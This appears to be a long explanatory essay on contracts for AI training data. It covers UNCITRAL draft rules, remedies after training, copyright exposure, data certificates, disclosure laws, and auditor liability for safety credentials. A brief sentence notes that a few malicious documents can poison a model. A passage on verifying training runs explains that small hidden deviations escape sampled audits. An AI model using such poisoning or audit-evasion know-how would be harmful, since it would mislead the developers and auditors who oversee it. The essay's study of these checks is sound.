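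The developer could also argue that the UNCITRAL draft requires the supplier to provide the data "in compliance with applicable law", and that this duty has no knowledge requirement. Selling pirated books breaks copyright law even if the seller didn't know they were pirated. The broker could answer that the draft has a separate rule for third-party rights, and that the UNCITRAL note describes this duty as mainly about regulation such as privacy law, so a developer would be safer with an express warranty.

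If data was lawful to use when the supplier delivered it and a new statute bans that use two years later, the change in law alone gives the developer no claim under Principle 7. The developer bears the risk of new law unless the contract shifts that risk to the supplier.

Under both texts, a supplier that sells data may keep using it and provide it to others unless the contract forbids this. A developer that pays extra for exclusive data therefore has to get exclusivity written into the contract.

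Some suppliers would promise almost nothing. Under Principle 10, a party that merely authorises access to data and has no meaningful influence on the deal does not have to promise any particular data quality or rights, and the recipient must indemnify it against foreseeable third-party claims. UNCITRAL has been considering a similar exception for "passive" provision, where the supplier only has to allow access and not obstruct it.

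It is unclear whether UNCITRAL's draft rules will cover publishers that open their websites to AI developers. UNCITRAL's *The "passive" provision of data* (2026) summarises discussion at a June meeting of a news publisher letting a software company use its published content to develop a model. One suggestion was that this isn't a "provision" of data, which would put the deal outside the rules. UNCITRAL's working group was due to take up the draft again in Vienna on 5 October 2026.

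### Deleting the data doesn't undo the training

Suppose the developer trains a model on the 10,000 e-books and then learns that 2,000 are pirated. It can easily delete those files, but it can't simply remove their effect on the model, because training adjusted the same parameters in response to every book. Researchers have developed "machine unlearning" methods that reduce the influence of chosen data, but for large models there is no generally accepted way to prove that the influence is gone. The only sure method is to retrain without the pirated data, starting from a checkpoint saved before training on any of it.

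Rejecting the dataset is a poor remedy, even if a court would treat it as goods. The developer has probably accepted the data by using it. Returning a copy also wouldn't restore either side to its earlier position, because the supplier never lost its own copy and the developer keeps whatever the model learned. Hopkins and colleagues observe more generally that AI supply chains lack the modularity that makes failures easy to isolate and correct in other industries.

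The default rules don't solve this. If the law requires a recipient to return data, both texts let the recipient erase its copies instead, as long as the supplier still has the data or gets it back first. Neither provision mentions models. Both texts leave other remedies mainly to national law, although some UNCITRAL delegates wanted a list that included termination, price reduction and compensation. *70th session of UNCITRAL Working Group IV*, by ICLRC, a Russian legal research centre that observed the March 2026 session, reports that the delegates found no equivalent of restitution for data. They also discussed erasing "derived data", which is new data that the recipient made from what it received.

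The UNCITRAL draft bars a recipient from passing the original data to others but lets it pass on derived data, so the definition of derived data could matter to a developer that wants to sell access to its model. According to ICLRC, the delegates agreed that something isn't derived data if a user can process it to recreate essentially the same data, or can use it as a substitute for the original. A supplier might argue that a model isn't derived data if it reproduces long passages of the supplier's books. But the draft excludes contracts for data that mainly performs a function, such as software, and it's uncertain whether a court would treat a model's parameters as derived data at all.

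### Substitutes for rejection

The buyer's best protection is to check the data before training starts, because rejection works badly afterward. Suppose a developer orders 20,000 medical answers written by doctors for $2 million. It could take them in four batches of 5,000 and pay $500,000 for each batch after its own doctors have checked a random sample of 300 answers. If they find no faults in the sample, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 50 answers in the batch (1%) are faulty. If a batch fails, the developer has lost time but has at most $500,000 at stake, and the bad answers never reach the model.

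Checking a sample of the data works for accuracy because a doctor can recognise a wrong medical answer, but reading a novel doesn't reveal who owns the rights to it. To check rights, the developer should instead pick, say, 300 books at random and give the supplier five days to produce the licence for each. The supplier might forge licences, but the developer could check them with the authors.

A holdback covers faults that appear after delivery. If the developer keeps back 10% of the price for six months, it still holds $200,000 when its first training runs reveal contradictory answers. A holdback gives little protection against copyright claims, because they can come years later and few suppliers would wait that long for their money. US rights holders have three years to sue, and most courts start counting when the owner discovered the copying or should have.

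Escrow, in which a neutral third party holds something for both sides, can help with a long delay. The parties can put the disputed money in escrow so neither has to trust the other to pay it later. They can also put evidence in escrow. A supplier may not want to give a customer the names of its doctors, because the customer could hire them directly or because privacy law restricts disclosure. An escrow agent can hold the names, contracts and consent forms and release them to an independent expert if a dispute arises.

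A supplier can easily replace faulty data by correcting the file and sending it again, as UNCITRAL delegates pointed out when they discussed remedies. Replacement is a good remedy before training but a partial one afterwards, because the corrected data helps only the next version of the model.

Once a model has learned from bad data, the developer needs money to retrain it. An indemnity typically doesn't cover retraining, and the supplier will probably argue that it is an indirect loss that the contract excludes, so the contract should name retraining as a recoverable cost. If the developer added the medical answers late in training, it could restart from a checkpoint and repeat the last stage for, say, $3 million. If the answers were in the training data from the beginning, a new run might cost $60 million. A supplier charging $2 million could reasonably accept a share of the $3 million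 but not of the $60 million. The parties could agree on a separate limit on the supplier's liability for retraining and require the developer to save checkpoints and restart from the latest clean one.

The developer also has to prove that the supplier's data caused its loss. If the developer mixed 40 collections and kept no record of which ones went into each training run, the supplier can blame the other 39. Comparing small models trained with and without the suspect data could help, but only if the developer has kept that data. Immediate deletion could destroy the evidence, so a contract that requires it should let an independent expert keep a sealed copy where the law allows.

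### The scale of copyright exposure

*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows how much unlawfully acquired books can cost an AI developer. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024, and in June 2025 the judge held that training on their books was fair use, an exception to US copyright, but that this didn't excuse keeping pirated copies in a permanent library. Anthropic then agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 works before legal fees. The judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025.

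Under the settlement, Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, and the copies it made from them, within 30 days of final judgment, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. It doesn't have to destroy or retrain any model.

Anthropic had downloaded the files itself, so it had no warranty or indemnity claim against a seller. The settlement also doesn't set a price for future cases. It covered only works that met certain conditions, including timely copyright registration, and a developer that bought books in good faith might owe less. Its figures can still be roughly compared with a liability cap.

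Suppose a broker sells a developer 10,000 pirated e-books at $50 each and caps its liability at the $500,000 fee. At $3,000 per work, the developer's exposure is $30 million, and the cap covers less than 2% of it. Even if a court awarded the normal statutory minimum of $750 per work, the developer would owe $7.5 million, 15 times the cap. At HarperCollins' price of $5,000 per title, 10,000 books would cost $50 million, so a cap equal to the fee would exceed the $30 million exposure.

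A low price from a broker doesn't reduce the damages for infringing a book, so a liability cap tied to fees protects the developer least on bulk collections with a low price per work. Suppliers are also least likely to have checked every title in these collections. For such collections, a cap per infringed work would match the risk better than a multiple of the fee, although the developer would still need to know that the broker could pay.

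### How laboratories have responded to problems with vendors

Most of the known splits between AI laboratories and data vendors have been about confidentiality. A vendor that commissions expert work learns which skills a laboratory wants to improve and may see unreleased model outputs. In June 2025, Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale AI, which organises people to write and label data, for about $14.3 billion. Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Google planned to leave Scale, which it had expected to pay about $200 million that year. OpenAI confirmed that it was winding down its work with Scale but said it had started before the Meta deal.

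Neither company publicly accused Scale of passing its secrets to Meta. They had a new reason to doubt Scale, and they could act on it without proving a breach because they were apparently free to stop ordering. A laboratory with a two-year minimum purchase would have needed a clause letting it end the contract if a competitor bought a large share of the vendor.

The same month, Business Insider found that Scale had kept confidential documents about work for Google, Meta and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could open. Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing. This was closer to a breach of a security promise, but it was a journalist's finding, and whether Scale broke a contract depends on terms that aren't public.

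Scale sued its competitor Mercor in September 2025, alleging that a former employee had taken more than 100 confidential documents about Scale's customers and tried to win one of those customers for Mercor. Mercor said it had no interest in Scale's trade secrets. In 2026, Mercor confirmed that it was among the companies affected by an attack on LiteLLM, an open-source tool for connecting to AI models. Wired reported in April that Meta had paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. Hackers claimed to have stolen a large amount of data, but their claim doesn't establish what they took or whether Mercor had been careless.

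No comparable break between Surge AI and a laboratory appears to have become public. Surge's known dispute is with its workers. A lawsuit filed in California in May 2025 alleged that Surge had wrongly classified them as independent contractors. If a laboratory's contract required Surge to follow employment law, a judgment for the workers could show that Surge had broken that promise, even if every answer they wrote was correct.

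## What can a certificate for training data prove?

A developer that doesn't want to rely on a data supplier's promise can ask for a certificate, a signed statement in which someone vouches for a property of the dataset. It might concern rights (the supplier has the right to license the data), origin (the data came from the stated people or places), quality (for example, the data is accurate or free of duplicates) or use (a particular model was trained on the data). Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a digital signature on a photograph can show which camera took it, but not whether the photographer's employer owns the copyright.

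### From the author to the training run

Suppose a company pays authors for 10,000 unpublished short stories and sells the collection to a developer. A complete chain of evidence would contain five records, most of which depend at some point on someone telling the truth.

| Record | What an auditor can check | Whose word remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source record for each story | That it exists and names a real person | The author's, that they wrote the story |
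| Licence | The terms and the signature | The author's, that they hadn't already sold the rights |
| Transformation log | Automated changes, by repeating them | The editor's, for changes made by hand |
| Signed fingerprint of the dataset | That nobody has changed the files since the company signed | Nobody's, but it covers only the files |
| Link to the training run | Very little at present | The developer's |

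The source record has to go back further than the seller. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) describes how ROSS Intelligence trained a legal search tool on thousands of question-and-answer memos from a third party. Thomson Reuters had refused to license content from its Westlaw database to ROSS, and the memo writers then worked from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of court decisions. A US appeals court held that ROSS's use wasn't fair use. A source record naming only the memo writers could have been accurate without showing that the memos were based on Westlaw headnotes.

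The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. Changing one comma in one story produces a different string. The company signs the hash with a secret key, and the developer can recalculate the hash on delivery to confirm that it received the files the auditor examined. This check costs almost nothing and is extremely reliable, but it cannot show whether the stories were stolen.

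After delivery, developers often clean the data, remove some of it and mix it with other collections, so the files used in training no longer match the seller's fingerprint. The seller's certificate can then help prove what the model was trained on only if the developer continues the transformation log, recording a fingerprint before and after each change.

In *Attestation across the AI Supply Chain*, Vincent (2026) proposes a common format for such records that would link contributors, models, evaluations and outputs. He expects it to raise the cost of producing data and leaves open who would count as a verifier.

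### Who checks the claims?

Fairly Trained, a non-profit founded by the former Stability AI executive Ed Newton-Rex, certifies AI models whose developers got permission for their training data. Its *Licensed Model Certification* requires all of the data to be licensed for training, under an open license that allows the use, in the public domain worldwide, or owned by the developer. A developer that relies on fair use for any of the data can't qualify. If another model generated some of the data, that model has to meet the same conditions.

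An applicant to Fairly Trained submits a written description of its data sources, its checks on suppliers' rights and its record-keeping. Fairly Trained reviews the submission and may ask for more information. The published procedure doesn't mention inspecting the training files or contacting the authors. A company with more than $10 million in revenue pays $500 to apply and $6,000 a year. The first-year total of $6,500 would buy less than 22 hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, enough to examine a company's procedures and a few contracts but not thousands of licences.

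Permission from an intermediary, such as a record label or stock image library, is sufficient for certification. This makes it practical to certify large collections, but the certificate then depends on the intermediary holding the necessary rights, and *Tasini* showed that even established publishers can be wrong about which rights they hold.

Fairly Trained re-evaluates each certificate annually. Between reviews, it relies largely on the developer to report changes, although under its *FAQs* it can withdraw a certificate without a refund if new information emerges. A certificate can cover a whole company, a product or a single model. An image generator may combine several models trained on different data, so Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* requires a company that certifies only some of its models to tell users which parts aren't certified.

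Uptake has been small. In December 2025, Fairly Trained listed 13 names under this certification, 12 of them in music or sound and the other a language model, KL3M. None of the leading AI developers was listed. The scheme has ties to rights holders, and its four advisers at launch included the head of the Association of American Publishers (SiliconANGLE, 2024). These ties give it a reason to promote licensing, but no obvious reason to certify applicants that haven't obtained licences.

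The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, has instead written a standard set of labels for datasets and leaves the checking to buyers. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, experts from 19 member companies chose eight labels. They cover where the data came from, what has been done to it since, who has legal rights in it, what privacy protection it needs, what type of data it is, when and how it was created, and which uses the supplier intends or restricts. The alliance's *Data Provenance Standards* (2023) also gives each dataset's record a unique ID.

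These labels make omissions easy to see. If the "generation method" field is blank, the developer knows to ask whether a chatbot wrote the text. But the label doesn't help the developer discover a false answer. IBM's chief privacy officer describes how the company led early testing of the standards (Montgomery, 2024), and IBM reports that they improved its internal reviews of datasets. However, IBM helped write the standards, and faster reviews aren't evidence that the answers are accurate.

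The standards body OASIS Open took over further development of the Data & Trust Alliance's Data Provenance Standards in 2025. OASIS Open's *OASIS to Advance Global Adoption of Data & Trust Alliance's Data Provenance Standards* (2025) describes how a buyer could use provenance information to accept a dataset, ask for changes or reject it. Rejecting a dataset in this sense means deciding not to use it, not refusing to pay for it under a signed contract.

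Content credentials attach evidence of how a file was made to the file itself. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and Google, publishes the technical standard. A camera or editing program records what it did, adds a fingerprint of the file and signs both. Anyone can then check whether the file or its record has changed since they were signed. Device makers apply to C2PA with evidence of their product's security, then get signing certificates from approved issuers.

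Those signatures are only as reliable as the devices that make them. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its credential service and revoked its certificates after a user got one of its cameras to sign an image it hadn't taken. Even a sound signature can't show that the people in a photograph agreed to its use in training. A missing credential proves nothing either, because many websites strip this information when users upload files.

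| | Fairly Trained | Data & Trust Alliance standards | Content credentials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the applicant submits | A written account of its data and procedures | Nothing; the seller fills in the labels | Evidence that its device or software is secure |
| Who checks | Fairly Trained | The buyer, if anyone | C2PA checks the product; software checks each signature |
| Fees | $150–500 to apply, $500–6,000 a year | None, as there is no certificate | Vary with the certificate issuer |
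| Renewal | Yearly | None | Signing certificates expire |
| Withdrawal | Possible, without a refund | None | Issuers can revoke certificates |
| Uptake | 13 names in December 2025 | IBM led early tests | Some cameras, phones and image generators |

Data sellers also advertise certificates that cover their management systems rather than their data. *Defined.ai Awarded ISO 42001 Certification, Strengthening Leadership in Responsible AI Data* (2026), a press release by a data marketplace, presents a certificate for the company's AI management system as a source of confidence in the "integrity, provenance, and reliability" of its data. ISO 42001 auditors examine whether a company has suitable procedures and follows them, but they don't certify each dataset the company sells. A developer that wants assurance about 10,000 particular stories therefore needs a document that includes the fingerprint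 of those stories.

Some sellers are close enough to the rights holders that their own assurances count as evidence. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers in Germany, launched a dataset of about 178,000 sound files in 2026 and described it as fully licensed. Music Business Worldwide's *As GEMA awaits its Suno copyright verdict* reports that GEMA developed the dataset with five music companies and supplies the rights to the compositions and the recordings. GEMA probably knows more about those rights than an outside auditor would. But it is still vouching for its own product, so a buyer would want the contract to state that the dataset is fully licensed.

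### Disclosure laws don't certify the data

The EU and California both require AI developers to describe their training data publicly. The EU's AI Act has required a summary for each new general-purpose model since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish one for older models. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the official template, which has three sections. They cover the developer and model, the data sources (including scraped pages, user data and machine-written data), and how the data was processed, such as the removal of illegal content.

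California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use*, the law requires developers to disclose their data sources, when they collected the data, whether it includes copyrighted or personal information, and whether they bought or licensed any datasets.

In both places, the developer writes the disclosure itself, and no official confirms it before publication. The EU asks for a broad summary rather than a technically detailed one, so a developer can comply without disclosing enough to identify each file. Neither law applies to a company that sells data but doesn't build models. A developer therefore has to get the information it needs from its suppliers by contract.

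Many developers at first ignored the EU requirement to publish summaries of their training data. Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries in January 2026 and found only five, none from a major developer. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) assesses them using 242 questions about clarity, completeness and similar qualities. Four passed, and the summary for Microsoft's Phi model failed. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss research model, got top marks throughout. An outsider can use such questions to judge whether a summary is clear and appears complete, but can't tell whether the developer left out a dataset.

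The EU's AI Office gained power to enforce the rule in August 2026. By the end of that month, it had sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no summary and hadn't joined informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A business that builds on another company's model can complain to the AI Office. A complaint might produce information the business couldn't get by asking, but it doesn't reduce what the business owes for the model.

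### What audits and tests find

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) traced the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that more than 70% of licences were missing on popular hosting sites and that error rates exceeded 50%. The sites often showed more permissive terms than the dataset's creator had chosen. A developer that copied licences from these sites into its own records would have copied those mistakes too.

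Duplicates are much easier to find, because a computer can compare every document with every other. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) reports that one 61-word sentence appears more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. A buyer of 10,000 stories can quickly compare all of them, so there is no sampling error. The contract only needs to define duplicates, for example as stories that share a passage of 50 words or more.

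Contamination, the presence of public test questions in the training data, is harder to rule out. A model that has seen the questions gets a higher score than it deserves. Lee and colleagues found that more than 4% of the text set aside for testing in standard datasets overlapped with the training text. A search for identical wording misses paraphrases. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions that the usual search for overlaps missed. The model scored about as well as the much larger GPT-4. They also found that 8% to 18% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, overlapped with two public training datasets. A certificate that describes data as "uncontaminated" should therefore name the tests the auditor searched for and state whether the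 search covered paraphrases.

Tests for machine-written text have improved but still make mistakes. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023. In OpenAI's evaluation, it caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. If a chatbot wrote 500 stories in a dataset of 10,000, a detector with those error rates would flag 130 of them along with 855 human stories, so about 87% of the flagged stories would be human-written.

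*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four newer detectors on nearly 2,000 human passages and machine-written counterparts. Only Pangram could limit false alarms to 0.5% of human passages without losing much accuracy. Suppose a detector with that false-alarm rate catches 95% of machine-written stories. In a collection of 10,000 stories, 500 of them machine-written, it would flag 475 of the 500 and about 48 human-written ones. That is good enough to estimate how much of the collection a chatbot wrote, but it's a weaker basis for refusing to pay a particular author, since about one flagged story in 11 would be human-written. Error rates could also be higher for stories than for the test passages, or when authors edit a chatbot's draft.

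Labels that promise human authorship also vary in how strictly they are checked. The News International's *Global push grows for 'Human-Made' labels as AI use expand* counts at least eight such schemes. Anyone can download some labels with little scrutiny, while other schemes use professional analysts and detection software, or audit a book at each stage of publication. An auditor who sees an author's dated drafts has better evidence than a detector score, although the author could still have copied the drafts from a chatbot by hand.

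Researchers have found that a small number of malicious documents can change a model's behaviour even when the rest of a very large dataset is clean, so a high average quality score doesn't show that a dataset is safe to use.

### Proving which data a model learned from

A developer may also need to prove what it did with the data. A publisher that licensed its archive for one model may want evidence that the developer didn't use it for another, and a customer may want to know that a model learned only from licensed text. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a scheme in which the developer commits to a record containing the training data in order, the training code and the model's checkpoints. The verifier repeats selected stretches of training and checks whether each one leads to roughly the next checkpoint. Another test takes less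 compute. Models tend to predict text better soon after training on it, so the record is suspect if a checkpoint shows no sign of having learned the data listed just before it.

Repeating a stretch of training requires access to the data and the model's weights, which developers guard closely. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to keep both private in June 2026. It would work in four steps:

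1. Before training, the developer publishes a combined hash of the dataset, the starting weights and the model's architecture.
2. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results. A device trusted by the auditor separately fingerprints the traffic between servers, which makes it harder to invent a training run that never happened.
3. Once the developer can no longer alter those hashes, the auditor picks training steps to check.
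4. The developer repeats each chosen step on its own GPUs and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the results match the published hashes.

The auditor can check the proof without repeating the training or seeing the stories, the weights or the architecture. The dataset's hash is a "Merkle root", which combines the hashes of many small pieces and lets the developer prove that one batch belonged to the dataset without revealing the others. If the developer has kept a log connecting the seller's fingerprint to this hash, the log and the proof together link the seller's data to the model.

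Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from making GPUs calculate in the same order every time. They leave out the cost of producing the proofs, and they assume that engineers can solve a problem with one common way of dividing a model among GPUs, for which current methods lose 64% to 89% of network bandwidth.

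Nobody has built the whole system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept to take about three years and list 13 open problems. Their first version would exclude much of current AI development because it wouldn't cover reinforcement learning, which developers use to refine models after the main training run, or "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token.

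Checking a sample of steps would also work better against large deceptions than small ones. If the developer secretly used other data in 1% of its steps, an auditor who checked 300 random steps would have a 95% chance of catching it. If it did so in one step out of 100,000, the chance would be 0.3%.

### A sample certificate

A useful certificate for the 10,000 stories would make a narrow claim and give the developer enough detail to decide how much to trust it.

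| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Scope | 10,000 English short stories, version 2, with the dataset's full fingerprint |
| Claim | At least 97.9% of the stories have their author's written permission for commercial AI training |
| Date | Checked 2–20 November 2026; expires after a year or if anyone changes the files |
| Method | The auditor drew 300 stories at random after the seller had signed the fingerprint, then read each licence and contacted each author |
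| Result | 298 valid permissions, one missing licence and one author who didn't reply |
| Error rate | 95% confidence in the claim, if the authors answered truthfully |
| Not covered | Literary quality, machine-written text, duplicates and use in any model |
| Liable for mistakes | The auditor, up to $1 million, if it didn't do the checks described; the seller, up to $2 million, if its records are false |

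The auditor counts the author who didn't reply as a failure. Otherwise, a seller could improve its result by keeping contact details too poor for anyone to trace who wrote the doubtful stories.

Two failures in a sample of 300 suggest that about 67 stories in the whole collection lack permission, but the number could plausibly be as high as 210. At about $3,000 per work, as in Anthropic's settlement, 210 infringing stories would cost the developer $630,000. Both liability limits exceed that amount. If the certificate capped the seller's liability at $100,000 instead, the developer would have a reason to pay less for the stories or ask for a larger sample.

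## Who answers for a false safety credential?

Unlike the sample certificate for the short stories, safety credentials seldom state who will pay if they are wrong, or how much. A developer may receive a clean audit report from a compute supplier and find that neither the report nor the contract states who compensates the developer if the auditor skipped the tests. Buyers also tend to assume that a credential covers more than it does.

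### What each credential covers

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | SOC 2 report | Model evaluation | Illinois frontier-developer audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | A company's procedures for managing AI | Controls over security and sometimes over availability, privacy or similar matters | One version of a model, on chosen tests | A developer's compliance with state rules on safety plans and disclosure |
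| Period | Three years, with yearly checks | One date (Type 1) or usually 3–12 months (Type 2) | The days or weeks of testing | Every year from 2028 |
| Examiner | A certification body | An independent accounting firm | The developer, an outside laboratory or a government institute | A third party with no financial interest in the developer |
| Conclusion | The procedures meet the standard | The controls were well designed and, in Type 2, worked during the period | The model did or didn't do certain things in these conditions | The developer did or didn't substantially comply |

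A company with an ISO 42001 certificate can follow a sound procedure for approving models and still approve a dangerous one. A SOC 2 report may help a developer judge whether someone could steal a model's weights from a data centre, but not whether the model would help someone build a weapon. An evaluation examines the model itself, but it can't rule out faults that the tests missed.

Illinois' audit mainly checks whether a developer follows its own plan, though it sounds the most like a safety inspection. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer choose the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities potentially catastrophic. An auditor could therefore truthfully report full compliance by a developer whose thresholds are too lenient.

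The auditor promises its client to do certain work with reasonable care, and the supplier promises the developer, at most, that it holds the credential. Neither promises that the system is safe, so none of these credentials is a general warranty of safety. A developer that wants a promise about the outcome has to ask the supplier for one, such as a warranty that only named employees can access the developer's weights.

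Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* recommends that companies check which systems a SOC 2 report covers, when the auditor tested them, how independent the auditor was and what has changed since. For example, a report that covers two data centres from January to June provides no assurance about a third that opened in August, even if the supplier runs the developer's machines there.

### When can a customer refuse to pay?

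A developer that rents compute can safely withhold payment over a missing credential only if the contract makes the credential a condition of payment or its absence is a material breach. A court might find a material breach if the developer can't put hospital records on the cluster without a SOC 2 report, but a minor one if the developer only wanted the report for its files. Withholding payment would be even riskier under a contract that forbids it, as CoreWeave's contracts do.

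A contract can set a security standard without entitling the customer to an audit report. CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI mentions SOC 2 only as an example of the standards CoreWeave must match. That mention alone doesn't oblige CoreWeave to provide a SOC 2 report. If CoreWeave's security were weak, OpenAI could claim a breach of the clause even if an auditor had issued a clean report.

A SOC 2 report has no official expiry date. It describes a past period and becomes less informative as that period recedes, so the contract should require a report whose period ended within, say, the last 12 months. A report covering the period to 30 June 2026 would then no longer qualify from 1 July 2027. An ISO certificate does have an expiry date, but the certification body can suspend it earlier, so the customer should check with that body instead of relying on a copy.

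A developer has the strongest remedies for a false credential if the supplier knew it was false. A developer that signed because of a forged certificate can normally cancel the contract for fraud and claim its money back, and New York courts won't enforce a liability cap to protect a supplier from its own intentional wrongdoing. Recovery is much harder if the supplier bought a report in good faith from an auditor that did no testing. A supplier that promised only to "maintain a SOC 2 report" could argue that it has one. The developer would do better with a promise that "an independent accounting firm performed the tests described in the report", because the supplier would then be in breach even if it didn't know the tests were never done.

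In 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for obtaining security credentials, of arranging false audit reports. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the whistleblower claimed that Delve fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and the security standard ISO 27001, and sent its customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper scrutiny. Delve denies the claims, saying that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the evidence it allegedly filled in for customers consisted of standard templates. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that clients including Lovable and 11x announced that they were moving to competitors. Neither publication independently confirmed that the reports were false.

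If a developer's compute supplier had used Delve, the accusations made the supplier's report doubtful but didn't prove a breach. The developer couldn't safely stop paying, but it could demand adequate assurance if the *Norcon* rule covered its service contract. A new report from an auditor with no connection to Delve would probably be enough. A developer that had told its own customers about the report should also warn them, because, as IANS Research points out, companies that relied on a flawed certificate may face liability too.

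### Who can sue the auditor?

Suppose a cloud company pays an accounting firm $80,000 for a SOC 2 report. The auditor carelessly fails to notice that former employees' passwords still work. A developer reads the report, signs a $20 million contract and loses $30 million when an intruder uses one of those passwords. The intruder also publishes thousands of patients' medical records.

The cloud company can sue the auditor for breach of contract, but the contract often caps the auditor's liability, sometimes at the auditor's fee. The company would probably recover nothing if its own managers gave the auditor a fake list of deleted accounts. New York's highest court held in *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010) that a company whose managers committed fraud generally can't recover from an auditor that failed to catch them.

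The developer has no contract with the auditor, so it has to rely on the law of negligence or fraud. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), an accounting firm certified a rubber importer's balance sheet and supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders and others. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1 million, but the importer was insolvent. New York's highest court rejected a lender's negligence claim. Judge Cardozo feared that otherwise a careless mistake could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

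The court did let the lender pursue a fraud claim. An auditor that certifies something without genuinely believing it, or ignores obvious reasons for doubt, may be liable even to strangers. A customer could therefore have a claim against an audit firm that signed reports without testing anything, but not against one that tested carelessly.

New York later relaxed the negligence rule slightly. Under *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985), an outsider can sue if the auditor knew that this specific outsider would rely on the report for a particular purpose and did something that linked the auditor to the outsider, such as dealing with them directly.

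Section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, is more generous to plaintiffs. It covers false information that a business carelessly supplies to guide others in their transactions. The plaintiff must belong to a limited group that the business intended to guide, or knew its client intended to guide, and must have lost money in the kind of transaction the business had in mind. The business needn't know the plaintiff's name. California's Supreme Court adopted this rule for auditors in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), which matters because many AI developers are based there.

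English courts consider why the auditor produced the report. In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), a company bought shares in an electronics firm and then took it over, relying on audited accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million when the firm had allegedly made a loss. The House of Lords held that the auditor owed the buyer no duty of care, because the law required the audit to help shareholders as a group supervise the directors, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares.

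These rules would probably lead to the following results if the developer sued the careless SOC 2 auditor.

| What the auditor knew | New York | Section 552 | England |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer would rely on the report for this contract, and the two discussed it | Can sue | Can sue | Can sue |
| The cloud company would show the report to a few unnamed bidders for this contract | Probably can't | Probably can | Possibly can |
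| The cloud company would advertise the report to the public | Can't | Probably can't | Can't |

A SOC 2 report normally restricts its use to listed groups, such as the supplier's customers and business partners. This wording can help a customer show that it belonged to a limited group, but before prospective customers can read the report, they often have to sign a letter agreeing not to hold the auditor liable. A developer with $30 million at stake could ask for a reliance letter, in which the auditor accepts responsibility to the developer up to an agreed amount. The auditor will charge for this, and if it refuses, the developer would have a reason to do more checks before signing with the supplier.

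The patients whose records the intruder published are in the weakest position, because they never saw the report. Courts are more willing to help outsiders who suffer physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman bought shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval and slipped the first time she wore them. A California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation, though not under the stricter rules that apply to manufacturers. But she had relied on the seal, and someone injured by a stranger's use of an AI model would usually not have relied on any safety credential.

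The litigation over French breast implants comes closest to that situation. Poly Implant Prothèse secretly filled implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical type. The German company TÜV Rheinland had certified the manufacturer's quality system under EU rules and visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000.

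In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or read the manufacturer's business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that the implants might not comply. National law would determine whether patients could claim damages. Schmitt lost in Germany's highest civil court later that year because nothing showed that TÜV Rheinland had overlooked such evidence. In 2020, the same court decided that a certifier could in principle be liable to patients and sent another case back for further examination. In 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

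The courts reached different results partly because they disagreed about what TÜV Rheinland should have noticed. An AI auditor faces a similar risk if it ignores a warning. Suppose an auditor hired only to review procedures sees an internal email about staff disabling a safeguard. Under the Court of Justice's reasoning, the auditor's narrow role might excuse it for not testing the model beforehand, but not for ignoring the email. But the medical-device rules exist to protect patients, and a voluntary ISO 42001 audit has no comparable law behind it.

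### The new laws in California and Illinois

California and Illinois passed three laws in 2026 that regulate AI audits. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the final text of the first, which lets California's Government Operations Agency designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and the procedures for suspending an organisation. A designated auditor may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary.

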